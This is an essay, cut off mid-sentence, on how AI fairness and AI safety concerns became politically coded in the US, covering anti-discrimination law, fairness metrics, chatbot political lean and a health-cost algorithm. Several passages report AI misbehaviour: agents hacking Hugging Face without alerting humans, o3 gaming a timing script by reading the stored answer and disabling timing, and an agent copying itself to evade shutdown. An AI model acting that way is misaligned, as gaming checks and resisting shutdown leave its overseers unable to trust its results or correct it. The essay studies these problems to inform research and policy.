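# AI risk, algorithmic discrimination and the political left: whether the concerns can be kept apart, and whether they should be

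## Two concerns about AI and the people who hold them

Two of people's many worries about artificial intelligence (AI) have acquired different political reputations in the United States. One is about discrimination. For example, an employer might buy software that ranks job applicants and marks women down, after the supplier trained it on records of past hires, most of them men. The other is about control of AI agents, programs that carry out a long series of actions by themselves in pursuit of a goal. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, disclosed that swarms of its agents had worked together to hack the software platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI itself, without alerting any human (Texas Public Radio, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, 2026).

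Many Americans regard talk of algorithmic discrimination as left-wing. Worry about losing control of AI has not been as firmly associated with one political side, and the people who write and campaign about it disagree over whether to distance themselves from campaigns against discrimination.

### What the terms mean

AI fairness is research and advocacy on AI systems that treat people or groups unjustly. It is the core of what people often call AI ethics, which also covers privacy, deepfakes, surveillance and data centers' energy use. Algorithmic discrimination means unjust differences in how an automated system treats or affects people by race, sex, age or another legally protected trait.

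Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait, as when hiring software lowers an applicant's score because she is a woman. Disparate impact occurs when a rule does not mention the trait but burdens one group more than another. If the software never sees an applicant's sex but deducts points for gaps in employment, and more women than men have such gaps, the rule has a disparate impact on women. A large part of the argument between left and right is about whether this kind of unequal outcome is wrong in itself.

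AI safety, in the narrow sense that most of the dispute concerns, is research and advocacy aimed at keeping advanced AI under human control and preventing catastrophe. Extinction risk is the possibility that AI kills all or nearly all humans. It is the most discussed kind of existential risk, which also includes a future where people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs.

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Häggström (2024) lays out the usual argument that this could happen. Engineers can, in principle, build a machine far better than any human at whatever it takes to gain power, and they may do so fairly soon. Unless they take great care over its goals, those goals may differ badly from ours. The "orthogonality thesis", that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, is meant to answer the objection that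 so intelligent a machine would know better. On this view, a brilliant machine could have making paperclips as its only final goal. "Instrumental convergence" is meant to explain why such a machine would threaten anybody. A machine can reach nearly any goal more easily if it stays switched on and gathers resources, so it has a reason to resist its operators whatever its final goal.

Häggström, who places himself mostly on the safety side, grants that none of this is proof. The Hugging Face hack is not proof either. The software acted outside its authority, which is one part of the argument, but humans could still stop it.

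A cause is left-coded when the public takes support for it as a sign of belonging to the left, regardless of what the cause claims. A left-coded claim may be true or false, and many conservatives may privately accept it.

### Where the two communities came from

Researchers studied fairness in tests before they studied it in software. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade discrimination by agencies that receive federal money (Title VI) and by employers with 15 or more workers (Title VII). People immediately began to ask whether the tests that schools and employers used broke the new law. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces today's measures of fairness back to the research that followed. In 1966 the psychologist Robert Guion defined unfair discrimination in hiring as a case where two people are equally likely to succeed at a job but one is less likely to get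 it. He also saw that this is difficult to measure, because an employer can observe who succeeds after being hired, but nobody can observe a probability of success beforehand. T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service proposed that a test is biased against a group if it consistently predicts worse results for its members than they go on to achieve. She compared SAT scores with college grades at three schools and, contrary to some expectations, found little evidence of bias.

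These were statisticians and psychologists working out what a statute required of them. Activists were involved too, and in 1969 the newly formed Association of Black Psychologists called for a moratorium on standardized tests. The technical work had faded by the end of the 1970s, with no agreement on how to choose among several competing definitions of fairness. It revived from about 2011, when computer scientists ran into the same problems. As Hutchinson and Mitchell point out, a test is structured like a machine-learning model, with questions in place of input features, so much of the old mathematics applies directly.

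Evidence about systems already in use shaped modern AI ethics. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) lists the founding studies, which documented higher error rates for some groups in face analysis, a health-care algorithm that referred too few Black patients, and discrimination in search engines. The field drew in social scientists and humanities scholars, and its working assumption is that harm arises from the setting in which people build and use a system as well as from the system itself.

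AI safety has different origins. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in a 1960 essay, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, that increasingly efficient machines brought the catastrophe of their dominance nearer. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of how the present AI safety community recruits and what it reads, dates that community to the early 2000s and finds three ideas at its base. Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to do the most good they can with the resources they have. Longtermism holds, roughly, that people in the far future count as much as people alive today. The study of existential risk asks what could end or permanently cripple humanity. Together, these ideas make a small chance of extinction an enormous moral problem, because so many future lives would be lost.

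Much of this thinking happened on web forums and in nonprofit organizations. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia and lost some of academia's strengths. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a billionaire, committed large sums to this work through a fund attached to his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. The exchange went bankrupt and the fund dissolved, but the community carried on.

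The people who studied discrimination and the people who studied loss of control had different training, different funders and little reason to meet. As early as 2021, *AI Development for the Public Interest* described the two groups as separate technical subfields, one focused on inequity and the other on extinction. Their work overlapped, but their researchers hardly talked to each other.

### How the quarrel became public

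Piper (2022) explained the split to general readers in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, an August 2022 article for the news site Vox. One camp, AI ethics, worked on privacy and on biased systems, such as one that refuses a woman the credit limit it would grant a man with identical qualifications. The other worked on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what we actually want as they grow too powerful for us to supervise. Piper thought the hostility between the camps unnecessary. She argued that alignment was in some ways the problem of bias "writ (terrifyingly) large", since in both cases society hands decisions to systems that it does not understand and cannot always audit. She noted that climate researchers who study today's heat waves do not spend their time condemning colleagues who model the worst case for the distant future.

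A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, also headed *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, quotes those passages and rejects the comparison with bias. It argues that we know roughly what harm discrimination does and how far it can go, whereas a misaligned AI could do nearly anything, most of it unconnected with discrimination. The reply still favors better relations between the camps. It treats Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as bad news for both, because a company that would not listen about racism, which everybody understands, was unlikely to listen about something stranger. (Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left in 2020 in a dispute over a paper about the flaws of large language models; Silva writes that Google fired her.) But the reply also makes an early version of the case for separation by ranking politicization, in which an issue becomes a dispute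 between parties, as a worse outcome than public ignorance of the danger.

Piper's climate analogy is weaker than it looks, because climate policy became a partisan fight in the United States even though climate scientists mostly get along. Neither she nor her critic dwells on this. Good relations between research communities may be worth having for their own sake, but they do little to keep an issue from becoming partisan.

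Relations between the two camps got worse before most people had heard of either. In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just begun working on safety at OpenAI, told an audience in Texas that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström, who reports the remark, thinks it overstated but truer than one might wish. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risk, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It gathered more than 30,000 signatures. Within days, Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) sorted the technology industry into factions by their response to the letter. A second open letter on existential risk followed that spring.

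Researchers in AI ethics objected, many of them angrily, that the signatories were dwelling on speculation while companies were already doing harm. The distraction claim, that attention to extinction risk takes attention or resources from harms AI already does, now reached a mass audience. By September, Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) described nearly all public statements about AI as cover for battles among deeply divided groups.

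### The two stereotypes

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) give the most careful account of this quarrel in *Views on AI aren't binary*. They capitalize "Ethics" and "Alignment" to show that they are describing caricatures, and they advise readers in a hurry to skip to the debunking.

The stereotypical member of Ethics cares about inequality, bias and the treatment of workers, sees these as social problems that technology amplifies, regards recent excitement about AI as hype, and holds developers responsible for what they build. The stereotypical member of Alignment cares about extinction, sees it as a technical problem, thinks the excitement is justified, and suspects that competition between companies and countries limits individual developers' choices. Ethics accuses Alignment of being a cloistered set of affluent white men, and some members of Ethics trace Alignment's whole outlook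 to eugenics. Alignment replies that this lumps together distinct ideas and that the danger is worth preventing no matter who first described it. It also complains that Ethics offers insults instead of arguments, and that working only on bias is like rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic.

Bristow and colleagues think some of the disagreement is real. Perhaps its deepest source is the factual question of how likely an AI agent is to ever escape control altogether, a probability Ethics tends to put near zero. The two camps also differ in their values. Alignment leans utilitarian and counts everyone, including future generations, while Ethics gives priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens.

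They reject the idea that people divide neatly between these two sets of views. Somebody can believe that AI companies hold too much power, that extinction is possible and that facial recognition is racist. Both camps want regulation and distrust the companies. Many people fit neither camp, and by 2026 Texas Public Radio's guide to the debate also included "effective accelerationists", who want AI developed as fast as possible, and a populist right that fears for jobs, children and religious tradition.

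Bristow and colleagues note that some people on both the left and the right take uncontrollable AI seriously, while others on each side do not. They read this as a sign that partisan politics had not entirely absorbed the divide "at present", meaning September 2024. They feared that it would, and that regulatory deadlock and culture war would follow. They withheld some of their references and thanked none of their advisers by name, citing the sensitivity of the topic. They also report, without naming the source, that someone had dismissed the concerns of Ethics as politically one-sided "pet issues", which is an example of left-coding within AI research.

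Their rejection of the stereotypes is persuasive as a description of individuals, but it fits the research literature less well. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) classifies 95.4% of 3,555 papers as not engaging with the tensions between the two fields. People may hold mixed views and still write for one audience at a time.

### The several meanings of "AI safety"

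The word "safety" makes all this harder to follow. According to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, the phrase "AI safety" once referred to practical matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, distinguish three ways of drawing the field's boundary today:

- On the broad conception, research counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Work on biased hiring software is then AI safety.
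- On the catastrophic conception, the field deals only or mainly with catastrophes that future systems might cause. Work on biased hiring software is marginal or excluded.
- On the engineering conception, what counts is the method, borrowed from the discipline that makes bridges and aircraft safe. This leaves out a good deal of the philosophical argument about extinction.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that researchers often say they hold the broad conception but act on the catastrophic one. They argue for adopting the broad one in practice too, partly because the name of a field affects whom governments consult. Bristow and colleagues make the related complaint that reserving "safety" for extinction risk implies that a biased police algorithm doesn't threaten the safety of the people it misjudges. Companies mostly follow the catastrophic conception. Silva reports that the safety frameworks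 of leading developers converge on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most have no trigger for discrimination, with Nvidia and Cohere as exceptions.

The term "AI safety" also covers content moderation, which means keeping unwanted material out of what a system produces. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's two examples of safety evaluation for a chatbot are checking whether it will produce hate speech and checking whether it will explain how to make dangerous chemicals. Developers also filter a model's inputs and outputs and call that safety. A voter who resents a chatbot for refusing to tell an off-color joke might therefore say he opposes "AI safety" without having an opinion on whether machines could escape control. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compared the phrase to "election integrity", which everyone claims to support and each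 side defines for itself.

### Three questions in one

Arguments about whether AI safety should stay clear of the left tend to conflate three questions. One is whether advocates can avoid the association, which depends on how the public comes to link an issue with a political side. Advocates choose their own words and allies, but not how journalists, opponents and party leaders describe them. They also share the word "safety" with people who mean something else by it.

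Whether people should keep the two concerns apart depends on what they would lose by doing so and what they owe to others. Someone who thinks algorithmic discrimination is a grave wrong might still want a separate campaign on extinction, so that conservatives can join it. Someone who cares little about discrimination might want the two groups to work together to win more votes.

Keeping the two concerns apart has a drawback if one audit would catch both a biased model and a deceptive one, or if one law could restrain the same careless company on both counts. How serious the drawback is remains less clear, because researchers can share a method for inspecting models without belonging to the same party or supporting the same platform or bill.

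## What counts as discrimination by an AI system, and why left and right disagree

Both the left and the right say they oppose discrimination, and some of the American right's biggest legal victories rest on that principle. In *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had violated the Constitution by taking applicants' race into account. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority: "Eliminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it." Somin (2023), in *The End of Race Preference in College Admissions?*, published by the Pacific Legal Foundation, which litigates against racial preferences, described the earlier rulings that had allowed race-conscious admissions as permitting "race-based discrimination". Justice Sotomayor also argued from equality in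 her dissent, writing that government may use race-conscious means to enforce the Constitution's guarantee of racial equality in a society that "is not, and has never been, colorblind".

Both sides claim the same heroes. Siegel (2011), in *From Colorblindness to Antibalkanization*, opens with Martin Luther King's 1964 argument that a runner who enters a race 300 years after his rival would have to do something impossible to catch up. She compares it with a 2010 petition in which the Tea Party, a conservative movement, professed to share King's belief in "a colorblind, post-racial society". Lawyers also disagree over Justice Harlan's dissent in *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision that upheld segregation. Conservatives treat the dissent as a founding statement of colorblindness. *The Prejudice of Caste*, a law review article, argues that they have overlooked the word "caste" in it and so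 obscured its attack on racial hierarchy.

Left and right disagree about what "discrimination" means, and legal theorists developed the two main definitions decades before anyone applied them to software.

### Anti-classification and anti-subordination

Both answers began as readings of the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states from denying anyone "the equal protection of the laws".

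The anti-classification principle is that government must not sort people by race. In a standard statement of it from 1995, which Siegel quotes, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that government must treat citizens "as individuals, and not as members of racial, ethnic ...". Someone who holds this view can accept a disparate impact but will reject a rule that mentions race, even one meant to help a minority.

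The anti-subordination principle is that government must not keep a disadvantaged group down. In a 1976 article, the legal scholar Owen Fiss argued that the Equal Protection Clause prohibits laws and practices that aggravate or perpetuate "the subordinate position of a specially disadvantaged group". Someone who holds this view will condemn a neutral-looking rule that falls hardest on such a group, unless an important public purpose justifies it, and can accept a racial classification that helps the group.

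Driver (2024), in *The Strange Career of Antisubordination*, points out that either principle would have been enough to decide *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case that ended legal segregation in schools. Segregated schools both classified children by race and marked black children as inferior. The principles conflict over affirmative action, as Fiss knew. The first affirmative action case had reached the Supreme Court two years before his article, and he wanted to keep judges from striking down the new programs. Since then, scholars have mostly linked anti-classification with conservatives and anti-subordination with liberals.

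The link is looser than it sounds, because opponents of affirmative action have long argued from anti-subordination too, as Driver, himself a liberal, shows. Thomas has written that such programs stamp minorities with "a badge of inferiority". Justice William O. Douglas said much the same in 1974, as did Derrick Bell, a left-wing critic of American race law, in 1979. Bell thought the programs put minority applicants under suspicion of incompetence. In the Harvard case, the plaintiffs attacked the low personal ratings of Asian American applicants. Fiss gave the stigma argument a couple of sentences, saying that he doubted whether anyone believed it. That was too quick, since Thomas, Douglas and Bell have all made the argument.

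Each principle has a well-known weakness. Anti-classification overlooks the disadvantage of King's late-starting runner, because once the rules are the same for everyone, it doesn't treat a gap left by the old rules as anyone's wrongdoing. Anti-subordination requires somebody to decide which groups count. A reply to Fiss in Boston Review raises this problem for immigrants who are not yet full members of the political community. It argues that Fiss cannot just say that unfavorable treatment makes them pariahs, because he first has to explain why they are entitled to equal treatment at all.

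American law contains both principles, which is one reason the argument continues. Since the 1970s the Supreme Court has held that a neutral rule with unequal effects breaches the Constitution only if somebody adopted it for a discriminatory purpose. Employment law is stricter. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) the Court read Title VII of the Civil Rights Act as covering disparate impact, and Congress wrote that into the statute in 1991. An employer whose neutral test screens out one group must show that the test is a business necessity. Siegel reports that Justice Antonin Scalia encouraged lawyers to ask whether this part of the statute is unconstitutional.

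### The same hiring software, judged twice

If the hiring software from the previous section lowers a score because the applicant is a woman, supporters of both principles will object, just as they both object to segregated schools.

Now suppose the system penalizes only gaps in employment. A supporter of anti-subordination can still object, unless the employer needs to know about gaps to judge how well a person will do the job. A supporter of anti-classification can object only if the supplier chose the penalty in order to keep women out.

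Then the employer notices how few women are reaching the interview stage and tells the program to add five points to every woman's score. Supporters of anti-subordination may see this as an overdue remedy. Now the objection comes from supporters of anti-classification, who see plain sex discrimination against the man who lost his interview by three points.

The courts have already faced this problem in a case that didn't involve AI. The city of New Haven gave its firefighters a promotion exam, and hardly any minority candidates qualified. Fearing a disparate impact claim, the city threw out the results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a divided Supreme Court held that throwing them out was itself disparate treatment.

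Many conservatives took *Ricci* as a sign that disparate impact law might be unconstitutional. Siegel reads it more narrowly. She thinks Justice Anthony Kennedy, who wrote the opinion, held a third view, which she calls "antibalkanization". On this view, government should avoid both extreme racial inequality and remedies that set people against each other by making race conspicuous. On her reading, New Haven may have gone wrong by announcing racial reasons for discarding an exam that people had already taken, whereas designing a fairer exam beforehand would have been acceptable.

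If she is right, one version of the hiring repair would offend fewer people. The employer tests the program before using it, finds that gaps in employment don't predict performance, and drops the penalty for everybody. No applicant's score then depends on sex. Kennedy has since left the Court, so it is uncertain how far this protects an employer. The example still shows that a person can care about unequal outcomes without wanting to adjust anyone's score by group.

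### Why the arithmetic cannot settle it

Statisticians can measure a system's fairness in several ways, but the measures conflict, so statistics alone cannot settle the philosophical question of what counts as fair.

The best-known case concerns COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both races, because about the same share of the black and white defendants who received it did reoffend. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) checked both claims against records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that both were true.

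She calls the two standards predictive parity and error rate balance. Predictive parity means that a high-risk rating is right equally often in each group. Error rate balance means that each group has the same false positive rate (the share of non-reoffenders whom the software wrongly flags) and the same false negative rate (the share of reoffenders whom it misses). If the groups have different base rates (the proportion of people who reoffend), no imperfect system can satisfy both standards.

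A made-up example shows why. Groups A and B have 1,000 defendants each, and the police will rearrest 50% of A and 20% of B. In both groups, the software flags 80% of the people whom the police will rearrest, and 80% of the people it flags will be rearrested.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Later rearrested | 500 | 200 |
| Rightly flagged (80% of those) | 400 | 160 |
| All flags (of which 80% are right) | 500 | 200 |
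| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Not rearrested | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% | 40 ÷ 800 = 5% |

In both groups, four out of five people the software flags are real cases, and it catches the same share of real cases. Yet it wrongly flags 20% of the harmless people in group A and only 5% of those in group B. Group A has more real cases, so the software makes more correct flags there and, at one wrong flag for every four correct ones, more wrong flags too. Group A also has fewer harmless people, so those wrong flags affect a larger share of them.

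Chouldechova puts the relation in one equation. Write *p* for the base rate, PPV for the share of flags that are right, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Then:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. Only the first factor differs between the groups, and the software's designers don't control it.

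Suppose a court nevertheless insists on equal false positive rates. The software could achieve this in two ways, but each would create another inequality. It could flag more harmless people in group B until the rate there also reached 20%. That would mean 160 wrong flags and 160 right ones, so a flag would be right only half the time in group B, compared with 80% of the time in group A. Keeping group B's flags 80% right would take 640 right ones, but only 200 people in the group will be rearrested. Alternatively, the software could flag fewer people in group A until the rate there fell to 5%, or 25 wrong flags. If 80% of flags must still be right, it could make only 100 right ones. It would then miss 400 of the 500 people in group A who will be rearrested, compared with 40 of the 200 in group B.

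The COMPAS figures show the same pattern less sharply. In the Florida data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova found a substantial imbalance even with the cutoff for "high risk" at 7 on the ten-point scale. ProPublica had used 4, which some critics complained was too low.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores instead of yes-or-no flags. They set out three conditions:

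- Of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 30%, about 30% should turn out to be real cases.
- People who are not real cases should have the same average score in both groups.
- People who are real cases should have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. Coming close to all three requires coming close to one of those exceptions. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so the same conflict arises whether a human judge or a program assigns them.

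Predictive parity can't simply be assigned to the right and error rate balance to the left, because anti-classification limits what a system may use and does not fix any statistic in advance. Software that has no information about race can still fail every one of these tests. The political difference appears when somebody proposes a repair. The direct way to equalize error rates is to set a different cut-off for each group, which means treating two people with the same score differently because of race. Supporters of anti-classification reject that on principle, while supporters of anti-subordination look at the harm the errors do. Chouldechova calculates this harm for a simple policy under which a flag brings a longer penalty. If a flag added twelve months in the example above, harmless people in group A would serve 2.4 extra months on average, and those in group B would serve 0.6.

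The theorem is also easy to overuse. It justifies only the inequality that is mathematically unavoidable, and a badly built system can be far more unequal than that. It doesn't apply to tasks like recognizing a face, which has a right answer that software could in principle always find, so a developer can cut the errors on dark-skinned faces without adding any on light-skinned ones. The base rates may also be wrong. Studies of reoffending generally count arrests, because nobody can count crimes that the police never hear of. If officers arrest people in group A for things they ignore in group B, the 50% and 20% rates exaggerate the real difference. A conservative who believes in colorblind government should object to that unequal policing as strongly as anyone, though perhaps more to the police than to the software.

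### The complaints that come from the right

Conservatives have fairness complaints of their own about AI. One is that chatbots lean left.

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) tested this in four ways, because critics had objected to earlier studies that relied on political quizzes. Such quizzes force a model to pick from fixed answers, which few real users do.

Rozado's first method compared vocabulary. He collected 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats in Congress use much more than Republicans, such as "gun violence", and 1,000 that Republicans favor, such as "balanced budget". He then had language models write thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures, and measured which party's phrases they used. To check the method, he applied it to a million news articles from 48 outlets, and the results agreed well with an independent rating of each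 outlet's politics (a correlation of 0.80). For the second method, an OpenAI model labeled the policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. For the third, the same model rated how warmly the texts described 290 politicians, judges and journalists. For the fourth, he gave each model three political quizzes, ten times each.

All four showed a lean to the left. The chatbots used more Democratic phrases, recommended mostly left-leaning policies, wrote more warmly about figures on the left and scored left of center on the quizzes. Rozado averaged the results to rank 20 models. Google's small Gemma 1.1 2b was the least biased, followed by Grok from Elon Musk's xAI, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was the most biased. Even the least biased model leaned moderately left. Base models, the raw systems from which developers make chatbots, leaned left much less, and on the quizzes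 they hardly leaned at all. That may mean much of the lean comes from the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. But base models often write incoherently, as Rozado notes, and that could hide a lean.

Because four methods agree, these chatbots probably did lean left of the midpoint between the American parties, but how far is much less certain. The vocabulary test found only a slight preference for Republican phrases in a model that Rozado had deliberately trained to be right-wing. He suggests that Democratic phrases may be more common in everyday English, in which case the test would make any model look further left than it is. Two of the four methods used a smaller model related to GPT-4o as the judge, and it may misplace the center, since GPT-4o itself ranked among the most left-leaning models. Rozado grants that a different mix of methods might produce a different ranking.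 Developers have also replaced GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 several times since, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

Rozado compared outcomes, found that they were worse for one side and called the difference bias, without looking for an instruction to favor Democrats. Inferring unfairness from such figures is much like the reasoning behind disparate impact, an idea many conservatives distrust when the subject is race. His proposed remedies, transparency and independent monitoring, are also familiar in AI ethics. The cases differ in that political opinion is not a protected trait under Title VII, and Rozado measured what chatbots write, not whether they serve Republican users worse. Still, anyone who finds his evidence troubling has accepted that a pattern of outcomes can be grounds for complaint without proof of intent.

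The other complaint is that developers alter what models produce for the sake of diversity. This reasoning is purely anti-classification, because it objects to changing the output on the basis of race or sex. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish between reducing bias and promoting "aspirational imaginaries". Reducing bias means correcting output that misrepresents the world because the training data did. Promoting aspirational imaginaries means shifting output toward the world as it ought to be, even where the data were accurate. Suppose that 30 in 100 chief executives were women and an image generator drew 10. Raising the number to 30 would correct an error, while raising it to 50 would express a hope, which some people would call a lie. In 2024, Google's image generator drew racially diverse soldiers for Nazi Germany, which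 was wrong even by the standard of accuracy.

Left and right could agree on the move from 10 to 30 more easily than either might expect, because a picture that matches the facts satisfies both a conservative who wants truth and a progressive who dislikes stereotypes. But they would first have to agree on what the facts are, and on whether a model should copy a world that one of them thinks is unjust.

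### Which part is left-coded

Survey evidence loosely fits this picture. In March 2024 Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 1,756 Americans to rate from 1 to 7 how important various features were to them in choosing an AI service. Accuracy averaged 6.02 and safety, which they defined as preventing illegal, dangerous or harmful content, averaged 5.65. Reducing bias averaged 5.54, and promoting an aspirational view of society averaged 4.55.

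Reducing bias could hardly have scored so well if only the left cared about it. Democratic supporters rated it higher than other respondents did, but they also rated the other three features higher, including accuracy, so that gap alone doesn't show that fairness is a Democratic concern. The wording also limits what the results can show. The item on bias referred to "fairness and equity" across groups, and some conservatives may have pictured bias against themselves. The aspirational item mentioned "positive societal values" without naming any, so its low score doesn't show what respondents thought of racial diversity. No question covered disparate impact or separate cut-offs, where the legal dispute suggests the gap would be widest.

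Objecting to a machine that marks people down for their race or sex is not left-coded. Counting unequal outcomes as discrimination is left-coded when the subject is race or sex, though Rozado's study shows that people readily reason from outcomes when their own side is harmed. Remedies that adjust scores or pictures by group are the most left-coded. Remedies that change a rule for everybody, such as dropping the penalty for gaps in employment, fall somewhere in between.

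Most people who now use the term "algorithmic discrimination" hold the broader definition, which makes it hard to raise the concern on its own. Colorado's 2024 law covered unequal effects as well as unequal treatment, while the 2025 federal order against "woke AI" treated some of the remedies as the wrong to be corrected. An AI safety advocate can condemn software that marks women down without joining either party, but endorsing a bill that holds developers responsible for unequal outcomes takes a side in an American argument about equality that long predates such software.

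## What research on fairness and research on control have in common

People who disagree about what equality requires can still agree on why a piece of software went wrong. Engineers can rarely write down exactly what they want a system to achieve, so they pick something measurable that usually goes along with it and train the system to predict or maximize that instead. For example, a company that wants good employees might train its software on which past hires won promotions. Problems arise where the measure and the real aim differ. Piper's claim that alignment is the problem of bias on a larger scale rests mostly on the fact that both fields deal with systems that do well on the wrong measure.

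### Predicting costs instead of sickness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), one of the founding studies of AI ethics, shows the problem unusually clearly because the researchers obtained the inputs and scores of a commercial product. American hospitals and insurers run programs that give people with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programs are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use software like this product to help choose the candidates. The researchers also obtained the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year, by industry estimates.

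The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year. It used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for enrollment, and doctors received a prompt to consider anyone above the 55th.

Black and white patients with similar scores went on to have similar medical costs. Among the top 5% of scores, the average was $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons: poor patients struggle to reach a clinic or get time off work even when they have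 insurance, many Black patients distrust the medical system, and some doctors treat Black patients differently. Patients who get less care have lower bills, which the software counted as lower need. Even a perfect forecast of spending would therefore have reproduced the gap.

The researchers then trained new models on the hospital's data, again leaving out race and changing only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year. The flare-up model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. The choice of inputs may also matter, which *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines for the same case.

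The study's best-known figure is larger. According to the abstract, removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who qualify automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cutoff. The simulation measures the gap well, but using it as a policy would mean choosing patients partly by race. Changing the target would avoid this because the same rule would apply to every patient, just as it does to every applicant when an employer drops the penalty for gaps in employment.

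Doctors had the final say over most patients, and they hardly corrected the score. The group they enrolled was 19.2% Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from picking at random among patients with similar scores, and the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. This is relevant to people who work on control because they also often rely on a human to catch a machine's mistakes.

### Gaming the score

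The hospital's stand-in measure was wrong from the start, and the software didn't make it worse. Safety researchers worry more about reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the job.

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, described several examples in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, it asked o3, a model that OpenAI had released that spring, to make a program run faster. A scoring script would time the new program and compare its output with the correct answer. The code that o3 wrote searched the running script for the answer the script had already computed, returned that answer, and disabled part of the timing. On one set of AI research tasks, METR caught o3 gaming the score in about 30% of runs. On a larger and more varied set the rate was below 1%, probably in part because the model usually could not see how the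 scoring worked. OpenAI has since replaced o3, so these rates are out of date, but the same problem can arise with later models. METR wanted a fast program but could only reward a high score, which a model can get without making the program faster.

### Where the likeness ends

In both cases, somebody wanted one thing but measured another. The forecast of costs was accurate and the agent's score was high, so the usual checks, which used those same measures, revealed no fault. People discovered the faults only when they looked at medical records in one case and the agent's code in the other.

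But a gap between the stand-in and the aim is not discrimination by itself. If spending had understated everyone's illness to the same degree, the hospital's score would have been a poor guide to need but fair between the races. It discriminated because the error differed by race, as a result of racial inequality in American medicine. Reward hacking can happen without any such history, and it doesn't single out a group.

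Better technology also affects the two problems differently. A more capable version of the hospital's software would forecast costs more accurately but do about the same harm. A more capable agent may find loopholes that a weaker one would miss, and may conceal them. The hospital could fix its software once it knew about the fault, because its own records contained a better measure of sickness and the software could not resist. The fear about future agents is that nobody will have a better measure, because the agents' work will be too complicated to check, and that some agents will act to prevent correction.

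A system can have either problem without the other. An agent that treats every applicant, patient and defendant equally could pass every fairness audit and still copy itself to another company's servers when its operators try to shut it down. The hospital's score would have failed a fairness audit badly, but there was no danger of it doing anything except rank patients. Both concerns also include cases with no stand-in, where the system does exactly what its user wants, such as when an employer who wants fewer women tells his software to reject them, or when an obedient chatbot helps a terrorist build a weapon.

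### How language models value lives

A stronger reason to connect the fields is that a single experiment sometimes bears on both. The most debated example is *Utility Engineering* (2025), in which safety researchers studied whether language models have anything like a stable set of goals.

The researchers described two outcomes to each language model and made it choose one by answering "A" or "B". They used its answers to many such pairs to fit a statistical model that gives each outcome a utility. The wider the gap between two utilities, the more reliably the language model chooses the outcome with the higher one. The main experiment used 500 outcomes and 23 language models. Larger models chose more consistently. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes were circular, meaning that a model picked X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X.

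To compare lives, the researchers varied both the number of people and the group they belonged to, and fitted a curve for each group:

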